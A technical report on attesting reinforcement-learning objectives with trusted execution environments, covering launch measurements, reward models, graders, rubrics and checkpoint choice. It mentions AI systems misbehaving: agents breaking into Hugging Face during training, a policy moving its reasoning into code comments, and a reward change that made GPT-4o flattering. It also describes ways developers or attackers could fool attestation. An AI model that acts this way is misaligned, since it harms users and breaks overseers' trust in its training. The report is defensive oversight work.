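# Attesting Reinforcement-Learning Objectives Built on Reward Models, Graders and Live Environments

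## Launch measurements and reinforcement-learning objectives

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from a test suite, a second model that rates answers, a website the first model had to use, or a person, and their source determines what the training is for.

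Outsiders such as a regulator, a large customer or a rival laboratory bound by the same agreement may want to confirm that a particular model produced those scores, or that no grader read the private reasoning behind the answers. Usually they have only the developer's word. Remote attestation, a technique from computer security, gives them firmer evidence on one point by letting them check remotely which software a machine started with. How much this check can establish about a reinforcement-learning objective depends on the details of both the attestation and the training.

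### What the hardware signs

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, or alter without detection. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a design paper on running finished models for customers, lists three properties of such an environment: even the operating system's kernel cannot read its memory, debugging features such as breakpoints do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed proof of the code it runs. The environment can be as small as a single process, as in Intel's SGX, or as large as a virtual machine, as in Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. A training job needs an operating system, drivers and many libraries, so a virtual machine suits it better. The paper focuses mostly on confidentiality, but the signed proof matters more for checking a training run.

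The proof relies on the launch measurement, which is a hash of the code and configuration loaded when the environment starts. A hash function such as SHA-384 turns an input of any length into a short string, here 48 bytes. Changing one bit of the input gives an unrecognisably different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that produce the same string.

Intel (2025), in the base specification of its TDX module, describes how TDX measures a virtual machine at launch. The host software, which the operator controls and nobody has to trust, creates an empty machine and adds pages of memory to it. For each page, the TDX module, which is Intel software that sits between host and guest, feeds the page's address into a running digest. It can then feed in the page's contents, 256 bytes at a time. A final command closes the digest, after which no more initial pages can be added.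 The loader may leave out the contents of pages that the guest will wipe anyway, so the digest records the build procedure and not necessarily every byte in memory. An operator who loads something else gets a different digest and has no command to overwrite it with the expected one.

On TDX, this first hash covers only the firmware and the machine's initial configuration, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. Measurements of the kernel, its command line and its first file system go into separate registers, which work differently, as described below. A verifier who checks only the launch measurement has therefore checked the program that loads the operating system, but not the operating system or anything that runs on it.

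A hash supplied by the operator alone proves nothing, so the hardware has to authenticate it. Software inside the protected environment requests a report from the TDX module and supplies 64 bytes of its choice. The module returns the measurements, the security versions of the processor and of the module, and those 64 bytes, all under an authentication code whose key only the processor can use. Only the same processor can check that code, so another protected program, the quoting enclave, checks the report locally and signs it. Outsiders can verify the signature through a chain of certificates that leads from the signing key back to Intel. The signed report is called a quote.

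The 64 free bytes usually carry a nonce, an unpredictable number that the remote party has just generated. Without it, an operator could save a good quote, start different software and keep sending the old quote. If the signed quote contains the nonce, it must have been signed after the nonce was generated.

A fresh nonce does not mean that the measurements are new. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues warn in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document, that a device may have generated the signed values long before it signed them. In a long training run, a quote with a fresh nonce in the third week still contains the launch measurement from the first day. That measurement shows what the machine started with, but not what it has done since.

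### Who checks, and against what

The same document names the parties. The attester is the machine whose state is in question, and it produces the evidence, here the quote. The verifier checks the evidence against reference values (the hashes it expects) and endorsements, in which a manufacturer vouches for its hardware, and then issues a result. The relying party uses that result to make a decision. In a training run, the attester would be the developer's cluster, the verifier might be an audit firm, and the relying party would be a regulator who must accept or reject the developer's account. The cluster can get a result from the verifier and present it to the regulator like a passport, or the regulator can forward the cluster's evidence to the verifier, as an employer does for a background check.

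One organisation may hold several of these roles, but if the developer also runs the verifier, the regulator is again largely relying on the developer's word. Birkholz and colleagues let a relying party demand evidence about the verifier before believing its results, which helps, but someone still has to do the first check.

Reference values, the expected hashes that a verifier compares with those in a quote, need scrutiny. A manufacturer can supply the expected hash for its firmware, but there is no such neutral source for a company's own training program. Someone other than the developer has to read the source code, build it, and confirm that the build gives the hash in the quote. Without this check, a match shows only that the developer ran the same program that produced the reference hash, without showing what that program does.

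A verifier will also receive evidence that it can only partly evaluate. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, defines a small set of answers for each property of a machine: the verifier can affirm it, warn about it, declare the machine untrustworthy in that respect, or assert nothing. One of the codes for asserting nothing covers evidence with elements that the verifier cannot evaluate, for instance when it can appraise only some parts of a composite device. That code seems to suit a reinforcement-learning cluster, with its graders, sandboxes and outside connections. A "cannot evaluate" result for the grader is more useful to a regulator than a single pass for the whole cluster.

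### Measuring what loads later

Most of what matters in training arrives after the machine has started: configuration files, model weights, task sets. Run-time measurement exists for these. TDX provides four run-time registers, each of which begins at zero when the environment is built. Software inside the environment can extend a register with a new value x, and Intel defines the operation as

Rₙ = SHA384(Rₙ₋₁ ‖ xₙ)

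where ‖ joins two strings end to end and xₙ is normally the digest of the new item. Suppose a training program loads a configuration file c and then the weights w of a reward model (a model that outputs a reward directly). Writing H for SHA-384, the register goes through

R₀ = 0
R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ H(c))
R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(w))

Loading the two files in the opposite order, or changing a single weight, would produce a different R₂. No command sets the register to a chosen value or removes an item from it. The only known way to reach R₂ is to start from zero and extend the register with the same digests in the same order.

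The verifier cannot interpret R₂, a 48-byte value, without the list of items. The software can keep this list in an ordinary, unprotected file, because the verifier recomputes the chain from it and compares the final value with the register in the quote. If somebody has deleted, added or reordered a line, the two differ. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2025), from Linux 6.16 a program can extend a register just by writing 48 bytes to a special file.

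The hardware computes the chain faithfully, but software inside the environment chooses which values to add and when. A program could hash one set of weights, extend the register with that hash, and then load a different set, and the quote would still look correct. The code that started earlier prevents this if it always hashes a file before using it, and someone has to read that code to confirm that it does. Birkholz and colleagues describe the general pattern as layered attestation, in which each stage measures the next one before starting it: firmware measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel could go on to measure an application. Every run-time entry therefore depends on the stages before it, back to the launch measurement. If one stage skips the measurement, or fetches a file over the network without hashing it, later entries do not repair the gap.

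The run-time registers add a good deal to the launch measurement because they can cover files that did not exist when the machine started. But they record only the events that the measured code reports.

### Accelerators and attacks on the hardware

Training happens mostly on GPUs, which sit outside the processor's protected area. Confidential GPUs extend the protection to them. In the setup of *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts the link between processor and GPU and the links among GPUs, and a GPU attestation report accompanies the TDX quote. Two separate reports could come from two separate computers, however. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) therefore puts the GPU's report into the user-data field of the TDX quote, so that one signature covers both.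 (This is the 64-byte field that also carries the nonce, so presumably what goes in is a digest.)

All of this assumes that the signing keys stay secret, but researchers have extracted them. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a probe for a server's memory bus for under $1,000, using second-hand parts and soldering irons. TDX encrypts memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always yields the same ciphertext. This let them recover an attestation key from a machine in fully trusted, up-to-date status, and with the key they could sign any report. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from another computer while the work ran without protection. Intel, responding to two related attacks on SGX, said that both assume an attacker with direct access to the hardware, and Chuang and colleagues note that Intel and AMD regard such attacks as out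 of scope. But physical access is not always necessary, as *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) concerns a software-only extraction of a root key seed on AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who rents machines from a cloud company and trusts it to keep them physically secure. It is poorly suited to checking a developer, who may own the building where the machines run. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting quotes only from processors known to be in physically secure places. For a training run, that would mean using machines in a third party's data centre, or placing inspectors, seals and cameras around the developer's own.

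### What the training maximises

The model in training is the policy. An episode is one attempt by the policy at one task, with everything it wrote, did and was shown, and the reward is the number that the episode receives. Take a task x from some collection D, place the policy in an environment e (the files, tools and tests for that task), and let it produce an episode τ. With θ for the policy's parameters, the objective is the average reward over all of this:

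J(θ) = E[ R(x, e, τ) ], with x from D, e from the environments for x, and τ from the policy with parameters θ acting in e

Knowing the objective of a run means knowing how the developer chose tasks, how the environments behaved, and how R turned an episode into a number. All of the training code can be public and still leave these three things unknown. The average reward also depends on the policy, because R matters only on episodes that the policy produces. The mix of episodes shifts as training changes the policy, so an error in R may have no effect for weeks, until the policy happens on behaviour that triggers it.

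To raise J, the training program needs its gradient, the direction in parameter space along which J grows fastest. The standard result is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, e, τ) · ∇ log π(τ; θ) ]

where log π(τ; θ) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the policy wrote during the episode. The derivation is short. The probability of an episode is a product of two sorts of factors, the probability of each token from the policy and the probability of each response from the environment. The gradient of any probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms in that sum do not contain θ, so they vanish when one differentiates.

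R ends up as a plain multiplier, so training doesn't require differentiating it, writing it as a formula or knowing how it was produced. The same few lines of code work whether the reward comes from a compiler, another language model or a human rater. This is very convenient for developers, but it causes most of the difficulty in attesting the objective, because the code looks the same whatever produces the reward.

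In practice the program estimates the gradient from samples. It lets the policy attempt the same task several times, say G times, and compares each reward with the average of the group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

θ ← θ + η · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(τᵢ; θ)

Aᵢ is the advantage of episode i, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. An episode with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting the group mean takes out much of the noise, because an easy task on which every attempt succeeds no longer pushes the parameters around. (An average that includes the episode's own reward shrinks the expected step by the factor 1 − 1/G, but leaves its direction alone.)

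### Four episodes

For example, four attempts at one programming task might earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, where 1 means the tests passed and 0 means they failed. The mean reward is 0.5. If a fault in the scoring also passes the second attempt, the mean becomes 0.75.

| Episode | Reward | Advantage | Reward after the fault | Advantage after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
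| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |

The second episode's advantage has changed sign, so training now reinforces a failed attempt as strongly as the two correct ones. The other three advantages have changed too, although their rewards were correct. Training reinforces the correct solutions half as strongly as before and penalizes the third episode, an ordinary failure, one and a half times as strongly. In general, changing one reward by δ shifts that episode's advantage by δ(1 − 1/G) and every other advantage in the group by −δ/G.

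Some training methods, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), also divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation. The four advantages are then +1, −1, −1, +1 before the fault and about +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 after it, so the one honest failure receives a larger penalty.

Some faults do no harm at this step. If a grader adds the same bonus to all four rewards, the mean rises by the same amount and the advantages don't change. If the fault had caused the third attempt to pass too, all four rewards would be 1, all four advantages would be 0, and the policy would learn nothing from the task. A reward affects the update only through its difference from the others in its group, so no one could reconstruct the update from a list of rewards without the groupings.

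### Where the target comes from

In supervised training, by contrast, the developer supplies a file of questions and target answers before the run begins. For each question x and answer y, the program lowers −log π(y | x; θ), which makes y more likely. If the measured code hashes the data file and the starting weights before using them, an outsider who has read the code and the file knows what the run was training the model to do, apart from details such as the order of the examples. Replacing an answer changes the file's hash, and therefore the value recorded in the register.

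Reinforcement learning has no such file. The rewards in the table could not have existed when the machine started, because the policy had not yet generated the four episodes. Something had to run the tests, or read the attempts and judge them, during training. If a reward model or test suite is inside the cluster, measured code can at least hash its file. A grader behind another company's interface is identified only by a name and a network address, and that company can replace the model behind it without changing a byte on the developer's side. A human rater has no hash at all. A training program that sends episodes to an outside grader and reads back a number has the same launch measurement whichever model answers, and whatever instructions that model was given when it passed the second attempt.

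## Stating the claim and listing everything that sets the reward

Training code runs the same way whatever produces the rewards, so a developer who wants to prove something about the objective must first state exactly what it is claiming. An invented run, called the example run, makes 500 updates to the policy, each from 2,000 episodes, for one million episodes in all. Hidden tests score 400,000 coding tasks. A grader, which is a language model that scores each episode against written instructions (a rubric), runs inside the cluster and scores answers to 300,000 open-ended questions. A reward model trained on human comparisons scores 150,000 episodes. A model behind another company's application programming interface (API) scores 100,000 browsing tasks on live websites. People score the remaining 50,000 episodes directly.

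A million episodes is a realistic size for a training run. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes auditing a reinforcement-learning run every one to three days, with each audit covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in 147 environments. The example run would supply enough episodes for ten to a hundred such audits. Its live websites are less typical than they used to be. In November, OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier models should train with no live internet access, after its agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published by the code-editor maker Cursor some months before that incident, describes training sandboxes that reach the internet through a filtering proxy.

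The developer makes three claims, each of which needs different evidence: only these sources set the reward, none of them received the chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before its answer), and none favours the developer's own products.

### Identity, exclusion and content

"Only these sources set the reward" is an identity claim, meaning that the run used the named components and no others. To make it checkable, the developer has to replace names with things a verifier can compare. For example, "our in-house grader" becomes the hash of a weights file, the hash of the rubric and the sampling settings. Measuring the file before the program uses it can then show that the program loaded the right one. Showing that the run used no other components is harder, because a hash of one file doesn't rule out a second. For that, the verifier needs either a complete record of which component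 produced each reward, or code that leaves no other route to the reward and that someone has reviewed for such routes.

The statement about the chain of thought is an exclusion claim, a claim that something did not happen. Developers make this claim because rewarding the reasoning itself may teach the model to write reasoning that looks good, which would make monitors that read it less useful. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 advise against letting automated graders see the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* recounts that graders had accidentally seen it in some of the training of recent OpenAI models.

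A single transcript with reasoning in the grader's input refutes the claim, but any number of clean transcripts can only limit how often this could have happened. If a verifier draws 3,000 episodes at random from the million and finds none with reasoning in the grader's input, the true rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Up to 1,000 episodes could still have the problem, and the limit doesn't hold if the developer left episodes out of the log. Measured code that strips the reasoning before any scorer receives the episode would be stronger evidence.

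Claims that data was excluded from training have the same difficulty. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) builds a signed chain of records, one per update, each binding the data to the state of the model before and after. A verifier can use the chain to check whether a given sample was in the training data. If the verifier has both the data and the final model, the method defends against undeclared data and false claims to have withheld something. If the verifier has only the model, it defends only against undeclared data. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. A similar chain for reinforcement learning would establish which rewards went into each update, but not what the grader had read before it gave them.

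A developer that claims to remove reasoning before grading should state whether the claim covers only a marked section of the output or reasoning wherever it appears. Cursor noticed its policy starting to leave long chains of thought in code comments. A grader that reads only the finished code would then see that reasoning, even though the developer could truthfully say that it had removed the reasoning section.

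"None favours the developer's own products" is a content claim, about what the reward encourages, and even a perfect identity proof cannot settle it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes attestation for a model that scores grant applications, states that if the rubric has a hidden bias towards some styles of proposal, attestation proves only that the system applied the same flawed rubric every time.

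The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluation group Apollo Research will assess a real content claim, "Training did not incentivize subversion", from inside OpenAI, with a team of six over four months. For the first stage, OpenAI is to provide models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, flagged behaviour, and researchers who can explain the context. Attestation could help establish that these materials are genuine, but most of the work is studying them.

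The claim also needs a definition of "favours". Cursor trains its model with the same tools as its product and penalises poor use of them, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. That makes the model better suited to Cursor's editor but doesn't make it recommend the editor, though a rival might still call it favouritism. The developer in the example run could commit to a narrower claim: if a tester takes answers that recommend the developer's product and swaps in a comparable rival's name, the average reward changes by less than 0.01.

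### One measurement, different objectives

Suppose the verifier has a single hash m that covers the firmware, the operating system and the whole training program, which is a better launch measurement than Intel's TDX provides. Two runs with the same m can still train the policy towards opposite goals.

The simplest way is to load the reward model's weights from storage after launch. Suppose a user asks which database to buy, and the policy writes two answers. One recommends a rival's product, which suits the user better, and the other recommends the developer's. Reward model w₁ scores them 0.8 and 0.4. Reward model w₂, which learned from raters who preferred the developer's product, scores them 0.4 and 0.8. The mean is 0.6 in both cases, so the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2 under w₁, and −0.2 and +0.2 under w₂. With g₁ and g₂ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, the updates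 are

with w₁: Δθ = 0.1 η (g₁ − g₂)
with w₂: Δθ = −0.1 η (g₁ − g₂)

The program, the starting weights and the two episodes are identical, but the policy moves in exactly opposite directions. Nobody can work out the objective from m, because the objective changes with w and m, a hash of the program, does not.

A grader on the network gives the same result, because m can cover the program's requests but not the model that answers them. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used this structure to prove to users that a safety filter checked an AI agent's response. The hardware measures the filter program at launch, but not the developer's private agent, which loads afterwards. In one of their setups, Llama Guard 3, the model that judges whether text is safe, runs behind an outside API. They acknowledge that trusting such services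 is the verifier's choice. Verification caught all three attacks they simulated, in which the developer changed a line of the filter's code, altered a byte of the signed document, or edited the response. They did not simulate swapping the model behind the API, which nothing in the signed document would have revealed.

In the third case, the verifier can have a hash of every file and still not know the objective, because another model writes the tasks during training. The launch measurement can cover that model's weights and prompt, but not the tasks, which do not exist yet. The task-writing model samples at random, and if it also sees the policy's recent failures, its tasks depend on everything the policy has done so far. Two runs with the same measurement might drift towards different tasks, such as editing spreadsheets in one and breaking into servers in the other.

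Published systems come fairly close to this. In *GLM-5* (2026), a report on Zhipu AI's model of that name, models drafted terminal tasks, built them with their test scripts and then refined them, though apparently before the run rather than during it. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes using intermediate checkpoints to filter the remaining questions to match the model's current ability, so which questions stay depends on the run. Fixing the random seed would not fully solve the problem. The GLM-5 team had to replace a GPU routine whose output was not deterministic, and in asynchronous training, which episodes reach which update depends partly on the speed of each machine.

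### What measuring more can fix

Measuring more works for the reward model's weights, because w₁ and w₂ leave different values in a run-time register, provided that nothing replaces the weights later without another entry. That condition can be hard to meet. Cursor's training system accepts new code and settings while the job runs, draining old processes and starting new ones, so a launch measurement would describe only its first version. A measured loader could hash every new version before starting it, but someone would have to read each one.

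Only the company that runs the networked grader can supply the missing evidence, by attesting its machines or at least by signing what it sends. The developer cannot supply it by measuring more on its own side.

Measuring more only partly works for tasks written during the run. The program can hash each task as it appears, so that the final register fixes the exact list. A verifier who checks at launch can learn only how the tasks will be produced. By the end of the run the tasks are available, and the register is enough to settle an identity claim about them, but for a content claim someone has to read a good sample. If the policy attempts each coding task eight times, a run of 400,000 episodes has 50,000 tasks to sample from.

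### The inventory

The developer's list of five sources is also incomplete. It omits the factors that determine how much each score counts, which episodes count, and which version of the policy the developer releases. The table lists these factors for the example run.

| Component | Where it runs | Who can change it | Fixed before launch? | Evidence that could exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training program and settings | Cluster | Developer | Only if nobody deploys changes mid-run | Launch and run-time measurements |
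| Starting weights of the policy | Cluster | Developer | Yes | Hash before loading |
| Sandboxes and hidden tests (400,000 episodes) | Cluster | Developer; authors of the software inside | Can be | Hashes of sandbox images and test files |
| Grader and rubric (300,000) | Cluster | Developer | Can be | Hashes of weights, rubric and sampling settings |
| Reward model (150,000) | Cluster | Developer; earlier, the raters who supplied comparisons | Can be | Hash of weights; records of its training |
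| Live websites (100,000) | Site owners' servers | Site owners | No | Saved copies of what the policy saw |
| Outside grader (the same 100,000) | Another company's servers | That company | No | Signed replies or that company's attestation |
| Human raters (50,000) | Outside any machine | Raters and their managers | Only the instructions | Signed judgments; the text of the instructions |
| Task mix | Cluster | Developer, or an automatic scheduler | Often not | Log of which tasks the run drew |
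| Reward weights | Cluster | Developer | Can be | Measured settings file |
| Penalties and bonuses | Cluster | Developer | Often not | Measured code; log of each term |
| Filters and retries | Cluster and outside services | Developer; whatever causes failures | The rules can be, their effects cannot | Log that includes discarded episodes |
| Choice of checkpoint | Outside the run | Whoever picks the model | Only the rule | Hash of released weights, matched to one update |

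Hidden tests, the cluster's grader and the reward model score 850,000 of the million episodes, so the developer could freeze the main scorer for 85% of the run before it starts. For the other 15%, outside parties or people set the reward during the run. But the items in the last five rows affect all one million episodes.

Reward weights matter whenever the program adds several scores together. Suppose the coding reward is a times the test result plus b times a score for tidy formatting. A correct but untidy solution earns a, and a tidy but wrong one earns b. If b is larger than a, the wrong solution earns more, even though every component is the one the developer named. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) reports a milder form of this. In its experiments, rewards for format and syntax rose quickly and levelled off early, while the test-based reward stayed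 low and noisy. The study warns that without careful weighting the easy terms can overwhelm the tests. Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to the model added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping the model from flattering people.

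Penalties can be subtle. Cursor subtracts a cost for effort,

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where k and q set the shape of the curve, and x is a weighted combination that includes the numbers of thinking tokens, tool calls and turns. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the cost is 2 at x = 3, 4 at x = 8 and 6 at x = 15, so extra effort costs most when the episode is short. If the example run uses a penalty like this, its reward depends on the length of the chain of thought even if no grader reads a word of it. The exclusion claim has to allow for that openly. Cursor also introduced new behaviour rewards during training when it saw unwanted habits, so a list of penalties from the first day may be out of date by the last.

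The update rule determines how much a small penalty matters. If four correct attempts at a task earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, the last marked down for a minor style fault, their advantages are +0.0025 for the first three and −0.0075 for the last. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns these into about +0.58 and −1.73, the same as if the last attempt had failed outright. Cursor gives this effect as its reason for not dividing. Without the division, though, a reward source scored from 0 to 10 affects the policy update ten times as strongly as one scored from 0 to 1, and the reward weights have to compensate. A verifier therefore needs both the update rule and the weights.

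The task mix is part of the objective, because the objective is an average over tasks. Cursor gave harder tasks more weight late in training, judging difficulty by signs such as the number of turns and thinking tokens. In the GLM-5 system, a scheduler adjusts task proportions automatically, so nobody chooses the final proportions in advance, and they can be known only if they were logged.

Filters and retries are the easiest parts to overlook because they look like housekeeping. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) reports a check of 14,601 coding environments before training, which marked 6.9% as invalid and allowed a limited number of retries where the infrastructure had failed. Removing invalid environments is sensible, but a filter applied during training can change what the policy learns. When a sandbox crashes, the GLM-5 system discards the episode and, if more than half of the group is still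 valid, fills the gap by repeating a valid one. In a group of four with rewards 1, 0 and 0 and one crash, repeating the success gives a mean of 0.5 and an advantage of +0.5 for each success. Repeating a failure gives a mean of 0.25 and an advantage of +0.75 for the single success. Crashes may also not be random. If careless solutions tend to exhaust the sandbox's memory, a filter that removes crashes also removes the penalty for carelessness. Retries can make it unclear which result counts, and the audits in *Avalon-M1* looked for sessions with more than one final result, or with results that the system had accepted after the final one.

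Developers choose a checkpoint after all the rewards have been computed, and that choice can still change the outcome. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to write programs whose correctness a checker could prove. Its score on held-out tasks peaked at 0.581 at step 430 and fell to 0.539 by the final checkpoint, while its reward on training tasks kept rising to 0.752. Picking step 430 is good practice, but it also means selecting the model with a score that was not used in the updates. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update because users in a trial liked it, although some expert testers felt that something was off.

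In the example run, a developer that saves a checkpoint every ten updates has 50 to choose from. It could release the checkpoint that most often recommends the developer's products, and all three of its claims about the reward would still be true. A claim about the released model therefore has to include the rule for choosing the checkpoint, and the developer should give the verifier that rule before the first update.

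## Fixing reward models and graders that run inside the cluster

The developer in the example run has to decide what its in-house grader and reward model each include before it can commit to them, because a weights file alone doesn't determine a score.

### What determines a score

The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a grader as a function of the model's parameters, the samples it judges and an evaluation context. A verifier who knows only the parameters therefore knows little about the scores. The reward used in the training step also depends on ordinary code that extracts the score from the grader's reply, rescales it and adds it to other terms. The developer has to hash all of the following.

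| Item | What could change unnoticed without its hash |
|---|---|
| Weights | The whole model |
| Numerical precision and inference software | Close calls between two answers |
| Tokenizer | The tokens that the model receives for the same text |
| Prompt template | Which parts of the episode the model reads, and in what order |
| Rubric | What earns points |
| Sampling settings | How much scores vary, and where a long reply stops |
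| Score parser | The number that a malformed reply turns into |
| Normalisation | How far one point moves the policy |
| Weights that combine several scores | How much this scorer counts against the others |

A reward model outputs its number directly, so it needs no rubric, sampling settings or parser. The other rows still apply to it.

Changing a reward model's numerical precision can reverse which of two answers it prefers. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a reward-model service that attaches a cryptographic proof to each score. To make the computation provable, they convert it to fixed-point arithmetic. The converted models preferred the same answer as the originals on 93.5% to 99% of pairs. Everyday reductions in precision may reverse fewer preferences, but a verifier can't assume that.

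Their system also shows why the tokenizer is on the list. The proof starts after tokenisation and takes the position of the last real token as given. The reward model reads its score from that token, so a service that supplied the wrong position would get a valid proof of the wrong score. Chat templates have a similar problem. In *Avalon-M1*, a server in front of the policy renders the template and keeps the exact tokens, while the software that runs the task handles only messages. A grader probably sits behind a similar server, which should then be measured too.

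The parser can matter as much as the model, because a one-line change to how it handles a missing score can change the advantage of every answer being compared. Suppose the grader gives three answers 8, 6 and 4 out of 10, and its reply on a fourth is cut off before the score. If the parser turns a missing score into 0, the rewards are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the advantages are +0.35, +0.15, −0.05 and −0.45. If it fills in the average of the other three, the rewards are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, and the advantages are +0.2, 0, −0.2 and 0.

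Normalisation is awkward to attest because it can depend on earlier scores. A program may subtract a running mean μ from each score and divide by a running standard deviation σ. The mean cancels out when the program compares the answers in a group, but σ doesn't. If σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the same gap between two answers' scores moves the policy twice as far. The developer can't hash μ and σ before launch, so it has to hash the code that computes them and log the values as they change.

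### Binding the scorer to the run

With the list complete, the developer can tie the scorer to the attested run as follows.

1. It writes a manifest, a short file that gives the name and hash of every item in the table.
2. An outsider reads the rubric, template and code, rebuilds the programs, and confirms the hashes.
3. When a grader server starts, its measured program copies each file into protected memory and hashes that copy.
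4. The program stops if any hash differs from the manifest. Otherwise it extends a run-time register with the hash of the manifest.
5. It generates a signing key and puts a hash of the public key, together with the verifier's nonce, into the free field of its quote.
6. It signs each score along with hashes of the manifest, the episode and the exact tokens that the grader received.

Developers may be tempted to skip hashing small text files, and the rubric is the worst one to skip. Suppose the measured program fetches the rubric from the developer's storage each time it starts. The launch measurement m covers the fetch instruction and the address, but not the file's contents. One line of the rubric reads "Give up to 3 points for recommending the option that best fits the user's needs." The developer changes it to "Give up to 3 points for recommending an option that works with our cloud service."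 The file's hash changes, but no program computes it, so m and the registers stay the same, and quotes from before and after the edit differ only in the nonce.

If the program adds the rubric's hash to a register before using the rubric, the next quote reveals the edit, but the grader still runs with the new text. If the program's source contains the expected hash and the program rejects any other file, the edit stops the grader. Bypassing this check requires changing the program, and therefore m. Pinning the hash in the source suits a rubric that should stay fixed for all 500 updates, while a register suits one the developer expects to revise.

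A file can still change between being checked and being used. The operator's disks sit outside the protected area, so a program that reads the rubric once to hash it and again to build the prompt could receive two different files. The program can prevent this by reading the rubric once and using only the copy it hashed. Large weights are harder to check because a server may stream them from disk to GPU in pieces, and the program then has to hash each piece on the way. It also has to repeat the check after every crash.

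In reinforcement learning, the trainer regularly sends new policy weights to the servers that run the policy. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes the engineering this took. Those servers need a function that replaces their weights while they run. If the developer uses the same software for its graders, somebody could use that function to replace a grader after it had passed its check. The grader's version of the software should leave the function out, and whoever reads the source should confirm that it is absent. Liao and colleagues prevent this substitution mathematically. One of their checks ties a weight value to a public commitment, and another confirms that the computation used that value.

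### An attested grader for grant proposals

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* develops most of this procedure for a funding agency. The agency wants to keep its model and rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them, but it also wants an auditor to be able to confirm that each proposal was evaluated as declared.

Software outside the trusted execution environment first hashes the applicant's file, converts it to readable text, removes hidden characters, flags phrases that look like instructions to the model, and hashes the cleaned text. Inside the environment, the measurement covers the inference program, the rubric, the prompt template and the weights (or a pointer to sealed weights). An independent verifier compares this measurement with a manifest that the agency signed and published in a log when it adopted its policy.

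The program then checks the hash of the cleaned text, joins the system prompt, rubric and proposal into one input, and hashes that too. It runs the model and signs a bundle that contains the hashes, the measurement, a timestamp and the evaluation. The signing key exists only for that session, and the attestation report certifies it.

An auditor with the bundle can confirm, without reading the rubric, that the approved model and rubric processed this text and that nobody edited the result, but can't tell whether the model judges well. The text is cleaned outside the protected environment, so the auditor has to repeat that step on the original file and compare hashes. The published manifest covers the model, rubric, template and runtime, but the design doesn't list sampling settings there. The bundle also doesn't include a count of attempts, so an agency could evaluate a proposal five times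 and file the bundle it liked best.

A developer could do the same with rewards, unless a measured trainer requests exactly one score per episode and accepts no other. In training, the score goes straight into the update, without a human panel like the agency's, which makes the final funding decision and can overrule a bad evaluation.

The design has no prototype and no measured cost. It recommends that an independent body hold the manifest, because an agency or developer that maintains its own has a conflict of interest.

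### Graders and trainers on separate machines

A training cluster runs many programs on many machines. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a typical loop for training coding agents, in which finished episodes and their rewards enter a data buffer, and the trainer consumes them and sends new weights to the inference servers. The Apertus team's trainer is also asynchronous, and its reward environments run on a separate cluster of ordinary CPU machines.

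In the example run, suppose the policy servers, grader servers and trainers each have their own trusted execution environment. A valid quote from every machine doesn't prove that those machines communicated with one another, because the developer could route the trainer's requests to an undeclared grader.

Ordinary encrypted connections don't solve this. They use TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, which traditionally establishes trust only in a peer's network identifiers (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026, *Attested Secure Channel Establishment*). The developer can issue a certificate to any machine in its own cluster.

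*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses an attacker who sits between a client and a genuine protected service, reads each request, passes it on and returns the real answer. The paper addresses secrecy, but an attacker in that position could also change a reward from 0.4 to 0.9 before it reaches the trainer.

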